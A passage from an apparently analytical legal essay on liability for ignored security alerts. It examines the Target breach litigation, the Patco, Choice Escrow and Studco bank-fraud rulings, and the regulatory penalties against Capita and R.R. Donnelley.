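FireEye's alerts of 30 November came about two days before the attackers began moving card data out of Target's network. Removing the malware that weekend might have prevented most of the theft, and the Senate staff concluded that acting on the alerts could have stopped it. But-for causation therefore looks easier to prove here than in the Hugging Face incident, where nobody published the time of the alert.

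It is less clear who saw the FireEye alerts. *Target knew of data breach Nov. 30, but declined to act*, a Reuters story in The Philadelphia Inquirer, cites a Bloomberg Businessweek report that a monitoring team in Bangalore received the alerts and passed them to headquarters in Minneapolis. Target's spokeswoman said that its team had evaluated a small amount of the intruders' activity and decided that it "did not warrant immediate follow up". But the banks, citing testimony from the manager of Target's security operations centre, argue that nobody was monitoring the FireEye alerts because Target never connected FireEye to the application that sent alerts to its staff.

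Target's statement and the banks' version could both be true, because Target did not say which alerts its team had evaluated. It may have meant the alert of 25 November, which an employee certainly read. This affects who is to blame, because an analyst may have had good reason to dismiss an alert, but whoever set up the product is at fault if an alert never arrived.

Two security consultants defended Target's staff to Reuters. FireEye had given the threat only the generic name "malware.binary", and the consultants thought the team probably received hundreds of such alerts a day. Target's own figures weaken this defence. Mulligan, Target's chief financial officer, told the Senate in *Written Testimony* (2014) that software narrowed more than a billion logged events a day to "a few hundred" for analysts to review. At ten minutes each, 300 alerts would take six or seven analysts one shift, which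 a retailer of Target's size could surely afford. But the analysts also opened dozens of cases a day for further assessment, and a vaguely named alert could easily have looked less urgent than the rest.

The banks' evidence points to a problem with escalation. The employee who read the alert of 25 November wrote that it "looked kinda suspicious to me", and noticed that someone seemed to be using a service account (an account meant for software) to reach every register in one store. The employee read the alert well, but a former security manager testified that Target had no formal process for following up possible threats or reporting them to senior executives. After Symantec's detection on 26 November, Target delayed changes to avoid disrupting Cyber Monday, one of the year's busiest online shopping days. More analysts would not have helped much if nobody was willing to interrupt sales.

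### Why Target had switched off automatic deletion

FireEye's product could delete malicious software automatically, but Target's security team had turned this function off before the attack, Businessweek reported, citing two people who audited the product's performance after the breach.

The consultants told Reuters that the vast majority of FireEye's customers did the same. The product sometimes mistook harmless data for malware, and deleting that data could halt a company's email and web traffic. A team that has just installed a detector also has little experience of how often it is wrong on their network. A mistaken deletion in the weeks before Christmas might cost a retailer a great deal in lost sales.

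Target left deletion to a person, so someone had to respond to the alerts promptly. John Strand, one of the consultants, thought it unfair to call Target incompetent, but he also said of the product, "You have to watch it and monitor it." If the banks are right that nobody was monitoring FireEye's alerts, Target had turned off the automatic response without replacing it with a human one.

The banks also alleged that in October 2013 Target disabled and removed key features of its Symantec software and left them off until after Black Friday. Their brief does not give Target's reason.

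### The banks' claim

When thieves steal card details, the bank that issued the card usually refunds the customer and pays for a replacement. In *Senate Hearing 113-531*, Senator Claire McCaskill put the cost of the Target breach to banks and credit unions at about $200 million. Visa's representative told her that if a merchant broke the industry's security rules, card networks make it repay only part of these losses. The issuing bank normally has no contract with the merchant, because the two deal through the card network and the merchant's own bank. To recover the rest, the banks needed a claim that did not depend on a contract with Target.

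Five banks and credit unions led the case on behalf of thousands of others. (Some banks also briefly sued Trustwave, which they said had assessed Target's security.) Their complaint of August 2014 made four claims:

- Target was negligent in failing to provide enough security.
- Target broke Minnesota's Plastic Card Security Act, which forbids businesses to keep certain card data after a transaction and makes them reimburse banks if a breach follows.
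- Breaking that law was negligence in itself, which lawyers call negligence per se.
- Target negligently failed to disclose the weaknesses in its security.

Target asked the court to dismiss all four claims. It argued against the negligence claim on the ground that it owed the banks no duty. Minnesota law generally does not require anyone to protect others from a third person's crimes, unless the two sides have a "special relationship", such as that between an innkeeper and a guest. Target argued that hackers had committed this crime and that it had no special relationship with the banks, because it had never dealt with them directly.

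The banks replied that they were suing over Target's own conduct. They argued that Target had created the danger by running poor security and turning off some of its protections, and that anyone could have foreseen that card issuers would pay for it.

### What the judge decided

On 2 December 2014, Judge Paul Magnuson of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota agreed with Target that the special relationship exception was too narrow to help the banks (*In re Target*, 64 F. Supp. 3d 1304). But he accepted that the banks had described an ordinary negligence case, because Target "played a key role in allowing the harm to occur".

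Magnuson then considered five factors that Minnesota courts use to decide whether a duty exists. He found it plausible that Target had caused foreseeable harm by "disabling certain security features and failing to heed the warning signs". He also found it plausible that this conduct had caused the banks' losses and made them worse, and that only Target could have protected the data. A duty would support Minnesota's policy of punishing companies that fail to secure card data. As for the burden on business, merchants and banks had already accepted similar duties to one another under the card networks' rules.

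The allegation that Target disabled a security feature helped the banks' claim more than the allegation that it ignored alerts. Magnuson called the allegation that Target had purposely disabled a feature that would have prevented the harm "itself sufficient" to plead direct negligence. He did not say that about the ignored warnings, which he mentioned only together with the disabled features. Turning something off is an act, and courts are more willing to find a duty when a defendant has acted than when it has failed to help. A company that left every protection on but never read its alerts could therefore argue that the ruling does not cover it. The banks would probably answer that the company chose to collect the card data and run the network, so its failure to watch that network is part of its own conduct.

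Magnuson also relied on the Plastic Card Security Act. He wrote that courts are reluctant to recognise a duty without support from the legislature, and that Minnesota's legislature had supported one for card data. A claimant in a state without such a law, or one whose medical records or trade secrets were stolen, would not have that argument.

He also let the claims based on the Act proceed. He dismissed the claim about undisclosed weaknesses because the banks had not said they relied on Target's silence, but gave them 30 days to amend it.

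None of this means that Target was negligent. When a defendant asks for dismissal, a US court assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and decides whether they would amount to a valid claim. Magnuson noted that he was deciding only whether the allegations were sufficient, not whether the banks would win. Target did not contest causation or damage at this stage, so he did not have to decide whether an analyst who took the alerts seriously would have reduced the banks' losses. He also did not decide how quickly a reasonable retailer would have responded to an alert named "malware.binary", or whether turning off automatic deletion was careless when most other customers did it too.

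### The settlements

ABA Banking Journal's *Case*, a summary for bankers, reports that the court later allowed the banks to sue as a class. This mattered because many small banks had issued only a few hundred of the stolen cards and could not have afforded their own case. The decision was not a finding against Target either.

Target had tried to settle with the banks that issued MasterCard cards earlier in 2015, but too few accepted. In August it agreed to pay up to $67 million to banks that issued Visa cards. In December it settled the class action for about $39.4 million, including roughly $19 million for MasterCard issuers. These two deals together come to about half of McCaskill's early estimate of the banks' costs. Target also paid $10 million to settle with consumers, and in 2017 it paid $18.5 million to end an investigation by 47 states and the District of Columbia.

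The settlements show that Target was willing to pay to end the banks' claim, but a company may settle to avoid the expense of a trial or the publication of embarrassing emails. They are therefore weak evidence of how a jury would have judged the handling of the alerts.

### When the only loss is money

In many US states, the banks would also have faced the economic loss rule, which prevents people from recovering purely financial losses in negligence when the defendant has not injured them or damaged their property. If a builder carelessly cuts a power cable, a factory whose machines are damaged by the power cut can usually sue the builder, but a factory that only loses a day's sales usually can't. Courts mainly justify the rule on the grounds that financial losses can spread to an almost unlimited number of people, and that businesses can often divide such risks by contract.

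The second reason is somewhat persuasive against card-issuing banks. They chose to join networks whose rules set how much a merchant must repay after a breach, and a negligence claim lets them ask for more than they agreed to accept. Visa's representative told the Senate that partial repayment was deliberate, because it gives both merchants and banks a reason to prevent fraud.

McCaskill argued at the same hearing that the company that has to protect the data should bear the risk, because otherwise it has less incentive to protect it. A bank can cancel a stolen card but can't read Target's alerts. The incentive argument is strong but easy to overstate, because a breach is expensive for the merchant even if the merchant never pays the banks anything. Target reported $248 million in breach costs, according to beSpacific, a legal research weblog.

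Courts have split, largely because each state has its own version of the rule. Midpage's case summary *In re Target Corp. Customer Data Security Breach Litigation* (2014) lists two federal appeals in which courts applied the rule to reject negligence claims over stolen data, one against the retailer BJ's Wholesale Club and one against the retailer TJX. In 2018 a federal appeals court also rejected banks' claims against Schnuck Markets, a grocery chain, under Illinois and Missouri law.

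Other courts have allowed such claims. In 2013 a federal appeals court let banks continue suing Heartland, a payment processor, under New Jersey law. It reasoned that the banks were an identifiable group whose losses Heartland could have foreseen, and that they might otherwise have no remedy. Courts applying Pennsylvania law have disagreed with each other. The court in the BJ's case found for the retailer in 2008, but in 2018 the state's supreme court let employees of UPMC, a hospital group, sue over stolen personal data. It held that the rule does not block a claim when the duty to take care exists independently of any contract.

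Magnuson did not mention the rule in the banks' case, probably because Minnesota largely confines it to disputes over defective goods. Sixteen days later he applied it to the claims of Target's customers, who came from all over the country, dismissing negligence claims under some states' laws and keeping others. Customers with the same complaint about the alerts could therefore win or lose depending on where they lived.

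A more recent case in the same court involves larger losses. In February 2024, criminals broke into Change Healthcare, a UnitedHealth subsidiary whose platform handles over half of US medical claims. The company discovered them nine days later, when they locked its systems, and took the platform offline for weeks. Medical practices and pharmacies could not submit claims or receive payment, and some could not pay their staff. In their complaint, summarised in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *In re Change Healthcare* (2025), these providers blame several failures, including weak monitoring. They believe a monitoring system should have flagged the intruders installing software, running administrators' commands and copying terabytes of data.

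Bloomberg Law's *UnitedHealth Stuck With Provider, Patient Suits Over Data Breach* (2025) reports that Judge Donovan Frank refused on 19 December 2025 to dismiss the providers' negligence claims under Minnesota law. According to the law firm Garfunkel Wild, he accepted that widespread disruption is a foreseeable result of poor security, and that providers may seek revenue lost through the shutdown even if nobody misused their data. That decision goes further than the Target ruling, because the providers lost money from a shutdown that the company itself imposed to try to contain the attack.

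Like the banks in 2014, the providers have shown only that their claim is legally sufficient. They may have more to prove about monitoring than the banks did. The banks could point to dated alerts and to an employee who had found one suspicious. The providers' complaint is that there were no alerts, so they would have to show that reasonable monitoring would have produced one within the nine days, and that someone would then have acted on it in time to make the shutdown unnecessary.

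## Patco and Choice Escrow: must a person review what software flags?

Target settled before any court decided whether it was careless to leave its alerts unanswered. Two federal appeals courts came closer to that question in bank fraud cases. In both, thieves used a company's stolen login details to send money out of its account, and nobody at the bank questioned the payments in time. The First Circuit ruled against the bank in *Patco* in 2012, and the Eighth Circuit ruled for the bank in *Choice Escrow* in 2014.

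### When a bank can pass the loss to its customer

Both cases depended on Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that US states have adopted for electronic payments between businesses. Under Article 4A, a bank ordinarily has to refund money that a thief sends from a company's account.

The bank can pass the loss to the customer if they had agreed on a security procedure for checking that payment orders are genuine and that procedure was "commercially reasonable". The bank must also prove that it accepted the payment in good faith and followed both the procedure and the customer's written instructions. New York changed the wording in June 2026, so a bank there must show it met its own obligations under the procedure.

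A judge, not a jury, decides whether a procedure was commercially reasonable. Under the statute, the judge considers the customer's wishes, the usual size, type and frequency of its payments, the alternatives the bank offered, and what similar banks and customers generally use (New York State Senate, *Authorized and Verified Payment Orders*, 2025). The official commentary sets a fairly low standard, requiring a procedure to be reasonable for that bank and that customer but not the best available.

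A procedure also counts as reasonable if the customer chose it after refusing a reasonable one and agreed in writing to be bound by payments made under it. The commentary in *Authorized and verified payment orders*, from the Kansas Office of Revisor of Statutes, calls this a safe harbour for the bank. A customer can still recover by proving that the thief did not get in through its staff, its systems or information it controlled, but this rarely helps a company whose computer was infected.

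### Patco: the risk scores nobody read

Patco Construction, a small property developer in Maine, used online banking at Ocean Bank mainly to pay its staff. It made these payments on Fridays, from computers in its own office, and never sent more than $36,634.74 at a time. Ocean Bank's software compared each payment with the customer's habits and gave it a risk score from 0 to 1,000. Patco's scores generally fell between 10 and 214.

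In May 2009, thieves logged in with an employee's password and the correct answers to her security questions. They made six payments, according to the First Circuit's opinion in *Patco Constr. Co., Inc. v. People's United Bank* (Lynch, 2012).

| Date in May 2009 | Payment | Risk score |
|---|---|---|
| 7 May | $56,594 | 790 |
| 8 May | $115,620 | Not given |
| 11 May | $99,068 | 720 |
| 12 May | $91,959 | 563 |
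| 13 May | $113,647 | 785 |
| 14 May | $111,963 | Not given |

The software listed reasons for the score of 790, including an unrecognised computer and an unusually large amount. Nobody at the bank looked at the score, and the bank paid out the next day. Some transfers failed because the thieves had used invalid account numbers, and the bank mailed notices to the home of one of Patco's principals. Patco learned of the thefts when he received the first notice on the evening of 13 May, and it called the bank the next morning. The thieves' transfers totalled $588,851. The bank blocked or recovered $243,407, leaving Patco $345,444 short.

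A high score was supposed to trigger security questions. But in June 2008 Ocean Bank had lowered the dollar threshold for those questions from $100,000 to $1, so every payment over $1 triggered them too. From then on, a payment that scored 790 got the same check as an ordinary payroll. Patco's staff also had to type their answers at least once a week, which gave keystroke-recording malware many more chances to capture them. The company behind the scoring system had warned in 2005 against relying on frequent security questions without further controls.

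A trial judge had ruled for the bank without a trial, but the First Circuit reversed. Lynch reasoned that the bank had increased the risk of fraud and then, when its software flagged a payment as likely fraud, neither checked the payment nor told the customer, although it could have done both. She emphasised that these failures together, rather than any single one, made the procedure unreasonable.

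*Patco* therefore does not require every bank to have a person read risk scores. Ocean Bank might have met the standard by giving customers tokens, devices that generate a new password for each use, as its parent company already did. But it used neither tokens nor manual review. Patco's expert weakened the bank's case by testifying that all her other bank clients with the same software used manual review or some other extra safeguard. Ocean Bank began reviewing high-risk payments by hand later in 2009, which suggests that the work was manageable.

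If someone at the bank had read the first score, the bank would probably have prevented the entire loss. It had until the next day to stop the payment, and one phone call would have established that Patco had not sent it. A reviewer who looked only at scores above 750, which the software's maker considered high risk, would still have seen the payment of 7 May, but would have missed the payments that scored 563 and 720. Both scores were far outside Patco's normal range.

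Patco did not win outright, because some facts were still in dispute. The bank argued that Patco ran a malware scan before copying its hard drives and so destroyed evidence of how the thieves got in. The two sides also disagreed about whether the bank had told Patco it could receive email alerts. Lynch left open what a customer must do to protect itself when its bank's procedure is unreasonable, and suggested that the parties consider settling.

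### Choice Escrow: the customer refused a second approval

Choice Escrow and Land Title, a Missouri company, held buyers' money until their property purchases were complete. Its bank, BancorpSouth, offered "dual control", which requires a second employee to log in and approve each payment. Choice declined and signed a waiver. It also declined a daily limit on transfers.

In November 2009, Choice forwarded the bank a warning about online theft and asked whether it could limit transfers to foreign banks. The bank replied that it could not block only foreign transfers, and again recommended dual control. Choice again refused, because one employee was often alone in the office. Four months later, thieves sent $440,000 from Choice's account to a bank in Cyprus. They had infected an employee's computer and could imitate that computer, so the bank's check for unfamiliar devices did not stop them.

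Choice argued that a reasonable procedure must have a person review every payment for irregularities. In *Choice Escrow and Land Title, LLC v. BancorpSouth Bank*, Wollman (2014) rejected this as an attempt to add a "rigid, foreign standard" to the law. Article 4A never mentions such a review, and it lists algorithms, codes and encryption among the procedures a bank might use.

He also found no evidence that this bank should have reviewed payments by hand. A bank executive testified that reviewing tens of thousands of transfers for about 400,000 customers would not be feasible, and Choice offered nothing to contradict him. Choice's expert said only that review "could be a very effective aid" against fraud. A court might rule differently on this point if a customer could show that similar banks used software to pick out a manageable number of payments for review.

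Wollman found BancorpSouth's security procedure reasonable largely because the bank had offered dual control, which would have forced the thieves to steal a second employee's details. The bank had no duty to review every payment, but that was not enough for it to win, because Wollman accepted that passwords and device checks alone may have been inadequate by 2010. Choice had understood the risk and refused dual control, so it bore the loss. The court also allowed the bank to seek its legal fees from Choice under their contract.

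Choice argued separately that the bank had not acted in good faith, because its staff should have noticed that the payment was odd. Six employees routed Choice's payments, and the note on this one read "invoice:equipment", a strange purchase for a company that holds money for property sales. But their job was to send approved payments to the right place, as Choice knew. Wollman wrote that the bank "would not be in business long" if they had to remember every customer's business. He contrasted the case with one where a bank allowed $5 million of overdrafts on an account that usually held nothing.

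### How far the two rulings conflict

ECLR's *Choice Escrow and Land Title, LLC v. BancorpSouth Bank* (2014), an article about the later case, describes the two decisions as contrasting. The law firm that represented Patco hosts the article on its website. Much of the contrast comes from the different facts of the two cases. Ocean Bank's software had flagged the payments, while the *Choice Escrow* opinion mentions no automated warning. Patco paid similar sums every week, whereas Choice's transfers followed no general pattern and ranged from a few thousand dollars to a few hundred thousand. BancorpSouth had twice offered Choice a control that would probably have stopped the theft.

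A judge could follow both rulings by holding that a bank need not have a person review every payment, but may have to act when its software flags one and no other safeguard is in place. That action could be automated. Software that held the payment until the customer confirmed it by phone would have answered most of Lynch's criticism. The Eighth Circuit cited *Patco* for a definition of phishing and for background on Article 4A, but neither rejected the ruling nor discussed its outcome.

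The courts disagree about how closely a procedure must fit the customer. Lynch criticised Ocean Bank's "one-size-fits-all" rule because Article 4A refers to the size, type and frequency of the customer's payments. Wollman read the same words as guidance for judges, and thought a bank could use one effective procedure for most of its customers.

They also differ on which safeguards count. Wollman considered only those the customer had agreed to or refused in writing, not anything the bank did on its own initiative. Lynch gave great weight to the unread risk scores without resolving Patco's argument that it had not agreed to every part of the system. Under Wollman's approach, a bank could run fraud detection that its customers never agreed to, leave the alerts unread, and argue that they have no bearing on whether its procedure was reasonable.

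A customer called Hegira sued Fifth Third Bank over unauthorised transfers. It pointed to the bank's fraud engine, risk scoring and alerts, but the judge ruled that Hegira had not identified any specific procedure the two sides had agreed on, ABA Banking Journal reports.

Receiving two approvals for a transfer does not guarantee that a bank will win in court. In 2023 a New York judge let a unit of the eyewear maker Essilor seek a refund from JPMorgan, although the bank had received two approvals for each disputed transfer (Stempel, *JPMorgan must face lawsuit by Ray-Ban maker over $272 million cybertheft*). The judge dismissed Essilor's negligence claim because the bank had no duty outside its account agreement to monitor for and prevent overdrafts.

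### Studco: thousands of warnings and no reader

A 2025 Fourth Circuit ruling is much more favourable to organisations that leave alerts unread. Scammers posing as a steel supplier persuaded Studco, a metal fabricator, to send four payments totalling $558,869 to an account at 1st Advantage, a credit union in Virginia. The payments named the supplier, but the account belonged to a woman whom the scammers had also deceived. The credit union's software recorded a warning for each payment, but it produced hundreds to thousands of such warnings a day and notified nobody. No one read the warnings about Studco's payments until Studco reported the fraud.

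The trial judge held the credit union liable, finding that reasonable routines would have exposed the mismatch at the first payment. The Fourth Circuit reversed the decision in *Studco Building Systems US, LLC v. 1st Advantage Federal Credit Union* (Niemeyer, 2025). It applied a different part of Article 4A, which lets the bank that receives a payment rely on the account number unless it knows that the name and number identify different people. An individual employee must actually know about the mismatch, so it isn't enough that someone should have known. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision in October 2025 (ABA Banking Journal, *U.S. Supreme Court declines to review Fourth Circuit ruling limiting beneficiary bank*, 2025).

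Hardy, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *Fourth Circuit Limits Beneficiary Bank Liability in BEC Schemes, Requires Actual Knowledge*, advise that banks may rely on automated systems as long as those systems are commercially reasonable. The Fourth Circuit's opinion protects banks more than this advice suggests, because Niemeyer wrote that the trial judge was wrong to hold the credit union liable for commercial unreasonableness at all.

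Niemeyer considered it impractical to review the warnings, since a missing middle initial could set one off. That is a good reason not to read them all, but it is a weaker argument against sorting them, because software could first have removed those caused by missing initials and misspellings. Even 1,000 warnings, at a minute each, would take about 17 hours, or roughly a working day for two people. Whether review was practical is irrelevant under the statute, because its drafters wanted payments to go through without anyone reading them. They put the loss on the person who dealt with the thief, and Studco could have avoided it by phoning its supplier.

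Under a rule that depends on actual knowledge, an organisation can benefit from not investigating. In late October 2018, a separate alert about overseas transfers led the credit union's compliance manager to investigate the account. Judge James Wynn, who agreed with the result for a different reason, thought this investigation might have given an employee actual knowledge of the mismatch before the last two payments, worth more than $150,000. On his view, the credit union was less exposed to liability while it ignored the account than after it started to investigate. Negligence law largely avoids this problem because liability depends on what a reasonable organisation would have known.

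*Studco* does not cite *Patco* or *Choice Escrow*, and it concerns the bank that received the money, not Studco's own bank. It is therefore a poor guide to what an organisation owes people whose data it has undertaken to protect.

### From payments to network intrusions

Soon after the *Patco* ruling, the law firm Pierce Atwood wrote in *Bank's Security Measures Held "Commercially "Un"reasonable* that the decision had far-reaching implications for all businesses that hold customer data. The court's reasoning may influence other courts, but the legal rule it applied does not cover all those businesses. Under Article 4A, the bank bears the loss unless it can justify its procedure, whereas in negligence the claimant must prove breach and causation. Because Article 4A governed *Patco*, Lynch did not have to decide whether a reviewer would have recognised the fraud.

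She also dismissed Patco's negligence claim, because Article 4A already sets the duties of both sides. Courts still dismiss such claims. Texas Bankers Association's *Crossed Wires* reports that in 2025 a New York court rejected an account holder's argument that JPMorgan should have warned him about suspicious transfers. But a bank's promises can matter. A Texas court found limits to Article 4A's bar on such claims in a case where the customer said Wells Fargo had promised "standard fraud protections and additional protections", according to the association's *Article 4A Preemption Has Limits*.

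Payments are also easier to stop than intrusions. A bank can hold a payment, phone the customer, and release it if it is genuine. An intruder keeps working while an alert waits in a queue, and stopping the intruder may mean disconnecting a server that other people need. FireEye made a similar check when it asked an employee about an unfamiliar phone. But most alerts concern machines, and there may be nobody who can say at once whether the activity was authorised.

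The managers of the Illinois supercomputing centre, whose team received far more alerts than it could read, could fairly make Wollman's argument that nobody could review them all. That argument is weaker for warnings that stand out as sharply as the risk scores on Patco's account or the burst of alerts from the hacked server at Illinois. An organisation that has paid for software to find such outliers can't cite the total number of alerts to explain why nobody reviewed the outliers.

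The defence that succeeded in *Choice Escrow* would help in fewer cases. An outside monitor might use it against an operating organisation that had refused round-the-clock cover or automatic blocking. The operating organisation could not use it against patients whose records an intruder stole, because nobody had offered them a safer procedure.

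## Capita, R.R. Donnelley and Medibank: regulators and unanswered alerts

The courts in the bank cases mostly had to decide who should bear a loss under payment law, so how well the bank monitored its alerts often didn't matter. Data protection and securities regulators can examine how a company handled its alerts directly. In October 2025 Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) fined the outsourcing company Capita £14 million, partly because its staff took 58 hours to act on a serious alert. In 2024 the SEC penalised R.R. Donnelley, a US marketing and communications company, over alerts that it and its outside monitoring firm had mishandled. Australia's privacy regulator has made similar allegations in court against the health insurer Medibank.

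### Capita: 58 hours from alert to quarantine

Capita runs services for other organisations and, as part of that work, administers more than 600 pension schemes. At 07:52 on 22 March 2023 an employee's laptop downloaded a malicious file, probably during web browsing. Within ten minutes Capita's endpoint detection software had raised an alert and rated it P2, the second-highest of four levels. The ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025) describes what happened next.

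| Time in March 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 March, 08:00 | The software raises the P2 alert |
| 22 March, about 08:50 | A second alert warns the security operations centre about a missed response target |
| 22 March, 12:21 | The attacker logs in with a powerful administrator account |
| 23 March, 13:06 | The software detects malware extracting passwords from the laptop's browsers |
| 24 March, 18:07 | Staff cut the laptop off from the network |
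| 29 March, 17:26 | Data starts leaving the network |
| 31 March, 00:22 | The attacker starts to deploy ransomware |

The attacker copied the records of 6,656,037 people. Depending on the person, these included bank details, passport scans, health information and criminal record checks.

Isolating the laptop achieved little by then, because the attacker had held the administrator account for more than two days. Capita still had almost five days before the attacker took any data. Its written procedure required staff to find out how far an attack had spread, but the ICO could not establish whether anyone had looked beyond the laptop.

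Capita objected to the 58-hour figure. It argued that its software had stopped the malicious process at once, and that the security team, unable to disconnect the laptop immediately, had raised a ticket to have it removed. The ICO accepted in *Capita fined £14m for data breach affecting over 6m people* (2025) that some automated action followed straight away, but this was not enough because the file had already run for long enough to install two more hacking tools. The ICO also noted that Capita had not mentioned the automatic response when first asked what it had done about the alert.

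The ICO also criticised the software's settings. It thought that a correctly configured product would have recognised the two tools, raised the alert to P1 and dealt with it. Its evidence was a data sheet in which the maker promises that users can quarantine a machine with a single click. A sales document is weak evidence of how a product performs on a real network. The ICO made no finding against the maker and blamed Capita, which had chosen and set up the product.

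### What more analysts would have changed

Capita aimed to respond to 95% of P2 alerts within an hour. Between November 2022 and March 2023, it did so for 19% to 29% of them each month. It missed its target for every level of alert in both the six months before the attack and the six months after. It often had only one analyst on shift.

The company said its team had been dealing with far more alerts than usual. This was partly true, because in the first three weeks of March daily alerts were 22% above the average for the previous six months, and P2 alerts had doubled. But the team had done even worse in December and January, when it had fewer alerts. No P1 alerts were open on 22 March, so the analyst had nothing more urgent to deal with.

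The ICO said three analysts per shift would be typical for an organisation of Capita's size. It cited studies suggesting that a team receiving about 200 alerts a day needs three to five analysts. Going from one analyst to three around the clock takes about nine more people, allowing for leave, and Capita then employed around 43,000. The ICO concluded that Capita could have afforded the extra analysts sooner, because it more than doubled the number per shift after the attack. The published notice omits the number of alerts Capita received, so outsiders cannot check whether three analysts would have been enough.

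The ICO found on the balance of probabilities that if Capita had isolated the laptop within one hour, or at the latest within four, the attack would have gone no further and the attacker would not have taken the data. The finding is convincing for a response within an hour, because the attacker took four hours and 21 minutes to gain the administrator account. A response at four hours would have left only 21 minutes.

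It is less certain that extra analysts would have produced that faster response. If Capita's analysts worked eight-hour shifts, about seven shifts passed before anyone isolated the laptop, even though the centre had received a warning about the delay within the first hour. Either the queue of P2 alerts was very long, or nobody was following up on overdue ones. The ICO lists poor training and inefficient processes as possible causes alongside understaffing, and it criticises Capita for checking the status of alerts by hand. Letting the software isolate the laptop automatically might have achieved as much as hiring nine people.

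Capita also argued that the ICO had no grounds for holding the company to its own targets. It said these were internal goals, deliberately stricter than what it promised clients, and that no law or contract required them. The ICO answered that it had to consider how an organisation's security works in practice, including the organisation's own procedures. It also looked up the response times that 16 other monitoring services advertised for similar alerts, which ranged from 15 minutes to four hours and averaged just over one hour.

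Without this comparison, a company could protect itself by setting an easy target, and a company with an ambitious target would look worse for setting it. Capita took more than 14 times as long as the slowest of the 16 services.

### The breach and the £14 million

UK data protection law requires security measures appropriate to the risk. The ICO found that Capita had fallen short of this by failing to respond effectively to alerts and by failing to stop an intruder on one machine from moving to others and taking over more powerful accounts. Capita's penetration testers had warned it about the second weakness several times.

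The ICO dated Capita's failure to respond to alerts from 1 September 2022, more than six months before the attack. Its arrangements for handling alerts therefore broke the law regardless of the attack. Another company with the same staffing and missed targets could be breaking the law today without having suffered an intrusion, although a regulator would be much less likely to find out.

The ICO described the breach as negligent, which is a factor in the size of a fine, not a finding of civil negligence. It based this partly on evidence that senior managers knew the security team was performing poorly. Someone had asked for money to improve the team in September 2022, and the company had approved the plan in January 2023, two months before the attack. Capita thus got little credit for having started to fix the problem. A company that never measures its response times would leave less of this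 evidence, but the ICO wrote that Capita's managers ought to have known about the problem even if they had not.

In April 2025 the ICO proposed fines totalling £45 million, with £25 million for the parent company, Capita plc, and £20 million for Capita Pension Solutions, the subsidiary that handled pension data. The ICO recalculated the fines after Capita responded.

| Step | Capita plc | Capita Pension Solutions | Total |
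|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point, based on seriousness | £38.7m | £31.5m | £70.2m |
| After mitigating and aggravating factors | £32.9m | £25.2m | £58.1m |
| After a check that the fines were proportionate | £11.5m | £8.8m | £20.3m |
| After settlement | £8m | £6m | £14m |

The starting points were 40% and 65% of the legal maximum for each company. The ICO made its largest reduction, 65%, at the third step, mainly because it was fining two companies in the same group for essentially the same failures. It also considered Capita's finances, its admission of liability and the possible effect on economic growth. The settlement then saved Capita another £6.3 million. In return, Capita admitted the breaches in full and gave up its right to appeal, so no tribunal has tested the ICO's reasoning about what a faster response would have prevented.

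*ICO fines Capita £14m for data breaches*, a summary by the law firm HSF Kramer, ranks the fine among the ICO's largest for a cyber breach, below the roughly £20 million that British Airways paid. Capita's fine comes to about £2.10 for each person whose records the attacker copied, or 0.6% of the group's annual turnover.

The pension subsidiary relied on security arrangements that its parent company had made for the whole group, and did not run the security team itself. The ICO still fined the subsidiary, because a company that handles personal data for others has its own legal duty to secure that data, and the subsidiary should have known what the duty required. The ICO noted that the pension schemes also have security duties, but that in the contracts it sampled, the schemes had given Capita the job of securing the data.

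Capita has received notice of a joint claim by 3,973 people. The ICO's finding about the delay may help them, because civil courts use the same standard of proof, whether something is more likely than not. But the ICO saw no evidence of significant actual harm, so the claimants may find it harder to prove their losses than Capita's delay.

### R.R. Donnelley: answering for an outside monitor

R.R. Donnelley stored the data of about 22,000 clients on its network. According to Hunton's *SEC Charges R.R. Donnelley for Ransomware Attack Response*, the company's intrusion detection system produced many complex alerts every month. An outside monitor reviewed them first and escalated the ones it thought important.

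On 29 November 2021 the system began raising alerts about malware. The monitor escalated three of them. R.R. Donnelley's staff reviewed these but did not investigate further or take the infected machines off the network, partly because they were relying on the monitor. The monitor also reviewed at least 20 other alerts about the same activity but did not escalate them.

On 23 December, 24 days after the first alert, another company that shared access to the network told R.R. Donnelley's security chief about suspicious internet traffic, and R.R. Donnelley began to respond. By then the attackers had installed encryption software on some of its computers and taken 70 gigabytes of data, including data belonging to 29 clients.

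R.R. Donnelley agreed to pay $2,125,000 without admitting or denying the findings, the SEC (2024) announced in June 2024. In its order, *In the Matter of R.R. Donnelley & Sons Co* (2024), the SEC found that the company had not given its staff or the monitor clear guidance on which alerts to prioritize and how to respond to them. The company had also not "reasonably" managed the resources that the monitor devoted to alerts, according to the order as quoted in Akin Gump's *SEC Cyber Enforcement Continues*. Hunton adds that it had not sufficiently audited the monitor's work, and Cooley's *SEC Settles Charges Against RR Donnelley Related to Cybersecurity Incident Disclosure* reports that its own staff had too little time for the alerts they received.

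The SEC therefore treated the monitor's mistakes as evidence that its client, R.R. Donnelley, had supervised it badly. The legal duties belonged to R.R. Donnelley as an issuer of securities, and it could not transfer them by hiring a contractor. The SEC did not have to decide whether the monitor had broken its contract, a question other clients have taken to court.

R.R. Donnelley is easy to criticise for the three escalated alerts, because its monitor had picked them out as important and its staff had read them. Responsibility for the other 20 is harder to assign, because both companies could see them, but a client hires a monitor so that it does not have to read everything itself.

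However, R.R. Donnelley could have checked a random sample of the alerts that the monitor did not escalate. Checking 5% of them would have given it a 64% chance of picking at least one of those 20 alerts, and checking 10% would have raised the chance to 88%. Sampling is poor at finding a single wrongly dismissed alert, but much better at finding an intrusion that keeps setting off new ones. The reviewer would still have to recognise the alert as serious before the attackers had taken the data.

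The D&O Diary's *SEC Files Settled Charges Based on Alleged Cybersecurity-Related Control Deficiencies* (2024) notes that the order emphasizes the time between the first alerts and the response, because that is when the attackers took the data. The order links the delay to the theft, but the SEC did not have to establish how much of the theft a prompt response would have prevented.

### Does accounting law cover intrusion alerts?

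The SEC found two violations. One was of a rule requiring companies to have procedures for getting important information to the managers who decide what to tell investors. R.R. Donnelley's procedures did not reliably get news of security incidents to those managers.

The other violation concerned "internal accounting controls". The Securities Exchange Act requires companies to have controls that give reasonable assurance that nobody accesses their assets without management's authorisation. The SEC counted R.R. Donnelley's computer network as an asset. On this reading, a company breaks accounting law if its alert handling is too weak to keep intruders out.

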